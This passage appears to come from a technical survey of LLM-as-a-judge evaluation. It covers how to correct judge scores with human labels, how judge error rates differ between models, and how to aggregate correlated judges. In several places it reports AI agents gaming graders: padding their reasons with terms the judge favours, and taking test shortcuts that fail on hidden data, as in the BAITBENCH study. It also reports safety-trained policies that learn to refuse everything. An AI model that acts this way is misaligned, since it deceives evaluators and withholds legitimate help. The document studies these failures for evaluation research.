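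Real systems also drift towards behaviour that the reward does not constrain. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that a policy rewarded only for safety may learn to refuse everything, so it adds rewards for helpfulness and for not refusing. In one of Wahi's systems, fixed checks limited how a prompt could change, but a judge graded the agent's written reasons. The optimiser filled those reasons with terms the judge scored highly, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not improve.

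A developer could add a check for the word "immediately" to the poisoning rubric, and the policy would learn to include the word. As in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, it might then move on to another flaw. People therefore need to keep reading some of the replies that pass every check.

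## 2023 to 2026: Correcting judge scores with human labels

People who check a sample of a judge's scores find individual mistakes and can estimate how often the judge is wrong. Developers can use those error rates to correct the result of a whole evaluation. A full correction has to account for the judge's misses as well as its false alarms, whereas the correction proposed for red-teaming in 2025 uses only the judge's precision and so doesn't account for misses.

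### From the flagged share to the true share

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It needs two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. If θ is the true share of harmful replies, the flagged share has the same form as the pass rate in Zhou's self-play study:

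flagged share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 30 percent of replies as harmful, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The corrected estimate of the harmful share is (0.3 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14 percent. In a set of 1,000 replies, about 143 would be harmful. The judge would catch 129 of them and wrongly flag 171 of the other 857, for a total of 300 flags.

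This judge overstates the share of harmful replies whenever the true share is below two-thirds. If it flagged less than 20 percent of replies, the corrected estimate would be negative. As with the industry jailbreak benchmark, a negative estimate can mean that the error rates were measured on the wrong kind of output.

The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify which of the 300 flags are false. Each reply would still get the judge's original verdict, so the correction can't repair a training reward.

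### The cost of not knowing the error rates

Developers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels, and that makes the corrected figure less certain. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, with p for the flagged share, a for sensitivity and b for specificity:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²b(1 − b)/m₀] / (a + b − 1)²

Here n is the number of replies the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless replies that people labelled. Suppose the judge scored 1,000 replies, and people labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies to measure its error rates. The table shows approximate 95 percent intervals for this example, without small-sample adjustments.

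| Method | Estimated share of harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 27–33% |
| Corrected, if the error rates were known exactly | 10–18% |
| Corrected, with error rates from 200 labels | 4–25% |
| People label 200 randomly chosen replies, no judge | 9–19% |

The raw score has the narrowest interval but is wrong. About 84 percent of the variance in the corrected estimate comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most replies are harmless. Lee and colleagues therefore propose dividing the labels unevenly. Their rule would assign about 154 of the 200 labels to harmless replies and narrow the interval to 5–23 percent.

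In this example, the developers would still do better to ignore the judge and have people label 200 random replies. According to Lee and colleagues, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can improve on human labels only if both are above about 85 percent, even when it can score an unlimited number of outputs. At 90 percent, it helps only if the true share is between 17 and 83 percent, and at 95 percent, only between 6 and 94 percent. Harmful replies often make up less than 6 percent of a well-trained chatbot's replies.

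None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini met it. The corrected intervals for six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena contained the true value at least 95 percent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, which is too wide to separate two similar models.

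A poor judge makes the problem much worse because the correction formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, describes judges that correctly identified more than 96 percent of correct outputs but fewer than 25 percent of incorrect ones. Their J is below 0.25, so the correction multiplies any sampling error in the flagged share by at least four.

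### Error rates that differ between models

The main advantage of this formula is that developers can reuse the labels. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, one labelled set can correct its scores for every new model, even one much safer or more dangerous than the old model.

But these rates can depend on how a model writes. Suppose models A and B each give harmful replies 20 percent of the time. The judge catches 90 percent of A's harmful replies but only 50 percent of B's, because B apologises before complying. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of each model's harmless replies, so in total it flags 22 percent of A's replies and 14 percent of B's. If developers correct both figures with the rates they measured on A, they get 20 percent for A and 10.6 percent for B, which widens a false difference of 8 points to 9.4.

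*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
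| Corrected with the same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the wrong answer more extreme, with an interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

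A shared correction can mislead even when the judge's error rates look similar for both models. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost exactly level, and the difference in the judge's J between them could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that can allow the judge's error rates to vary between kinds of output, which could help if developers know which kinds the judge is more likely to get wrong.

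### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach, which they developed for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. For an LLM judge, it works like this:

estimate = judge's average on N unlabelled replies + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on n labelled replies

The second term measures the judge's average error directly, so the method does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the labelled replies are a random sample of the same kind of replies as the unlabelled ones. Its variance is:

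variance = variance of (human label − judge's verdict)/n + variance of the judge's verdicts/N

Suppose the judge flags 30 percent of 10,000 replies as harmful. People label another 200 replies, chosen at random, and find 28 harmful. The judge flags 25 of those 28 and 34 of the 172 harmless ones, for a total of 59. The average difference between the human and judge labels is (28 − 59)/200, or −15.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the harmful share is 30 − 15.5 = 14.5 percent, plus or minus 5.6 points.

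The 200 labels alone would have given an estimate of 14 percent, plus or minus 4.8 points. Using the judge made the estimate less certain, because its errors vary more from reply to reply than the human labels do. When N is large, the method saves labels only if the difference between human and judge varies less than the human labels do. If the judge had caught 27 of the 28 harmful replies and wrongly flagged only 5 others, the margin of error would have fallen to about 2.5 points.

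A later version weights the judge's contribution from 0, which ignores the judge, to 1, which is the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight guarantees a variance no higher than that of human labels alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.4, which gives a margin of 4.1 points with 200 labels. Without the judge, the same margin would take about 275 labels.

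Unlike the sensitivity and specificity formula, this method generally needs new labels for each model. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the weighted version correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, below the entire interval.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that a judge can add to a random sample of human labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, then no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than this many times their number:

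maximum gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example with 28 harmful replies, ρ² is 0.28 and the maximum gain is 1.39. Scoring millions more replies with the judge would not raise this maximum.

They then proved that the gain is at most 2 if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gets a good score. On a two-choice test, the second condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This is common when developers test a new model that is better than any available judge.

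For safety, the model's score is the share of its replies that are safe. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are safe and the judge agrees with people on 900, making 100 mistakes. Its verdicts are most useful if it catches all 100 harmful replies and wrongly flags 100 safe ones. Half of its flags are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44 and the gain is 1.8. If 99 percent of replies are safe, the limit of 2 on the gain applies unless the judge agrees with people more than 99 percent of the time. High agreement alone does not guarantee any saving, because a judge that called every reply safe would agree with people 99 percent of the time and save no labels.

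The limit is higher when judging is easier than the task itself. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum gain is 4. The limit also assumes that the only labels are a random sample of the evaluated model's own outputs. Reusing labels from other models could save more, but error rates that differ between models then become a problem again.

In experiments with 2024 models, the possible gain stayed below 2 on MT-Bench and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain, but pushed it above 2 only for models clearly weaker than the judge.

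Dorner and colleagues also show why uncorrected scores are especially risky for new models. Suppose a judge answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge's answers are used as the answer key, A scores 95 and B scores only 85, even though B is more accurate, because B disagrees with more of the judge's mistakes.

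All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Clinicians often disagree about the safety of medical answers, so corrections based on different clinicians' labels could differ substantially. On a contested moral question, the corrected figure estimates how often the chosen raters would approve, which is useful only if their approval is the intended standard.

### A guarantee without human labels

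Because labels are expensive, some researchers have looked for guarantees that don't need any. In March 2026, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, proposed limiting how much a known kind of bias can affect the scores. They measure how far a judge's scores move after changes that should not matter, such as new formatting. They then pull the scores towards a central value and add random noise, so that:

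P(adjusted scores move by more than τ) ≤ δ

With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, an irrelevant change of the measured kind has at most a 1 percent chance of moving the scores by more than 0.5. The guarantee also covers unknown biases if their effect is no larger than that of the measured ones.

The method meets its guarantee mainly by moving the scores closer together. The guarantee holds for any amount of noise up to a maximum, and adding less noise preserves more information in the scores. An evaluation that gave every answer nearly the same score would also meet the guarantee, so the method's usefulness depends on how much of the original ranking survives. On an Arena-Hard benchmark with four judges, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61 to 99 percent with the judges' original rankings.

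Those correlations are with the judge's own verdicts, not people's. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the scores are accurate. A judge that overlooked a hundredfold dosing error in every format would pass, because its score would not change. The guarantee also applies only to the batch of answers on which the researchers measured the changes, and if they tested too few changes, the true failure rate could exceed δ.

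### Discounting judges that vote alike

Adding judges does not require human labels either, but their votes may repeat the same evidence. Suppose harmful and safe replies are equally common, and three judges are each right 80 percent of the time. Two judges call a reply safe and one calls it harmful. The reply has an 80 percent chance of being safe if the judges' errors are independent, but only a 50 percent chance if the two "safe" votes come from near-copies that always agree, because those votes count as one.

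*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) estimates how reliable each judge is and how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. It uses an Ising model, which represents links between yes-or-no variables. The simpler version is still a weighted vote, but it discounts redundant agreement. A more flexible version lets the links differ between positive and negative cases but needs more data. The paper also proves that, in some settings, a method that assumes independence keeps getting a fixed share of cases wrong however many judges vote, even though each judge is better than chance.

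Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, from August 2026, reports the results with ten judges.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Adjusted for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of retrieved text | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Quality of summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

The method learned only from the judges' votes, and the researchers used reference labels afterwards to measure accuracy. The gains of 7 to 10 points over a weighted majority are larger than Kohli's results would suggest, but the two studies used different tasks and methods, so they don't directly conflict. Votes alone can't reveal a mistake that all ten judges share.

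A few human labels may also reduce error more than extra judges do. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a test on feedback about 366 Python programs written by high-school students. A regression fitted to a small labelled set cut the largest error in the estimates to 1.2 percent, about half the largest error from the best ensemble of 14 models.

### A validation that can't correct the headline figure

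*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking by AI agents that build prediction models. Each task had an optional shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read the records of 1,258 runs by seven agents and, on average, classified 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking.

The judges agreed on 93.6 percent of the runs, with a kappa of 0.872. Agreement was weaker, with a kappa of 0.52, on a task where the data contained nothing to learn. One judge found reward hacking in 11.7 percent of those runs and the other in 21.0 percent.

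The researchers also collected 31 human labels, mostly on difficult cases. After they removed unclear ones, each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25 cases. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25, and their shared verdict was right on 18 and wrong on five. Each judge made six mistakes and shared five of them with the other, so agreement between the judges was a poor sign that they were right on these cases.

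As Prasad and colleagues acknowledge, the 76 percent accuracy is not an estimate for all 1,258 runs, because they deliberately chose hard cases. It also doesn't provide the sensitivity and specificity needed to correct the 57.1 percent. The true rate would be about 49 percent if sensitivity were 0.95 and specificity 0.80, but about 69 percent if the two values were swapped. The published margin of 2.6 points does not include this uncertainty.

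Some other evidence suggests that the judges were broadly right. On the two tasks with a real pattern to learn, runs they classified as reward hacking had a median gap of 1.005 between public and hidden error, compared with 0.012 for other runs. But the judges could see the hidden scores, so this is not an independent check. Human labels on a random sample of runs would allow a proper correction.

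Fiedler recommends that an evaluation state whether its figures are raw or corrected, how many labels it used, and whether each model had its own labels or all models shared one set. It should publish sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and explain which sources of random variation each interval covers. A comparison of two models should also report how much the judge's J differs between them. If J is low or differs widely, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than switching to whichever method gives the most favourable estimate.
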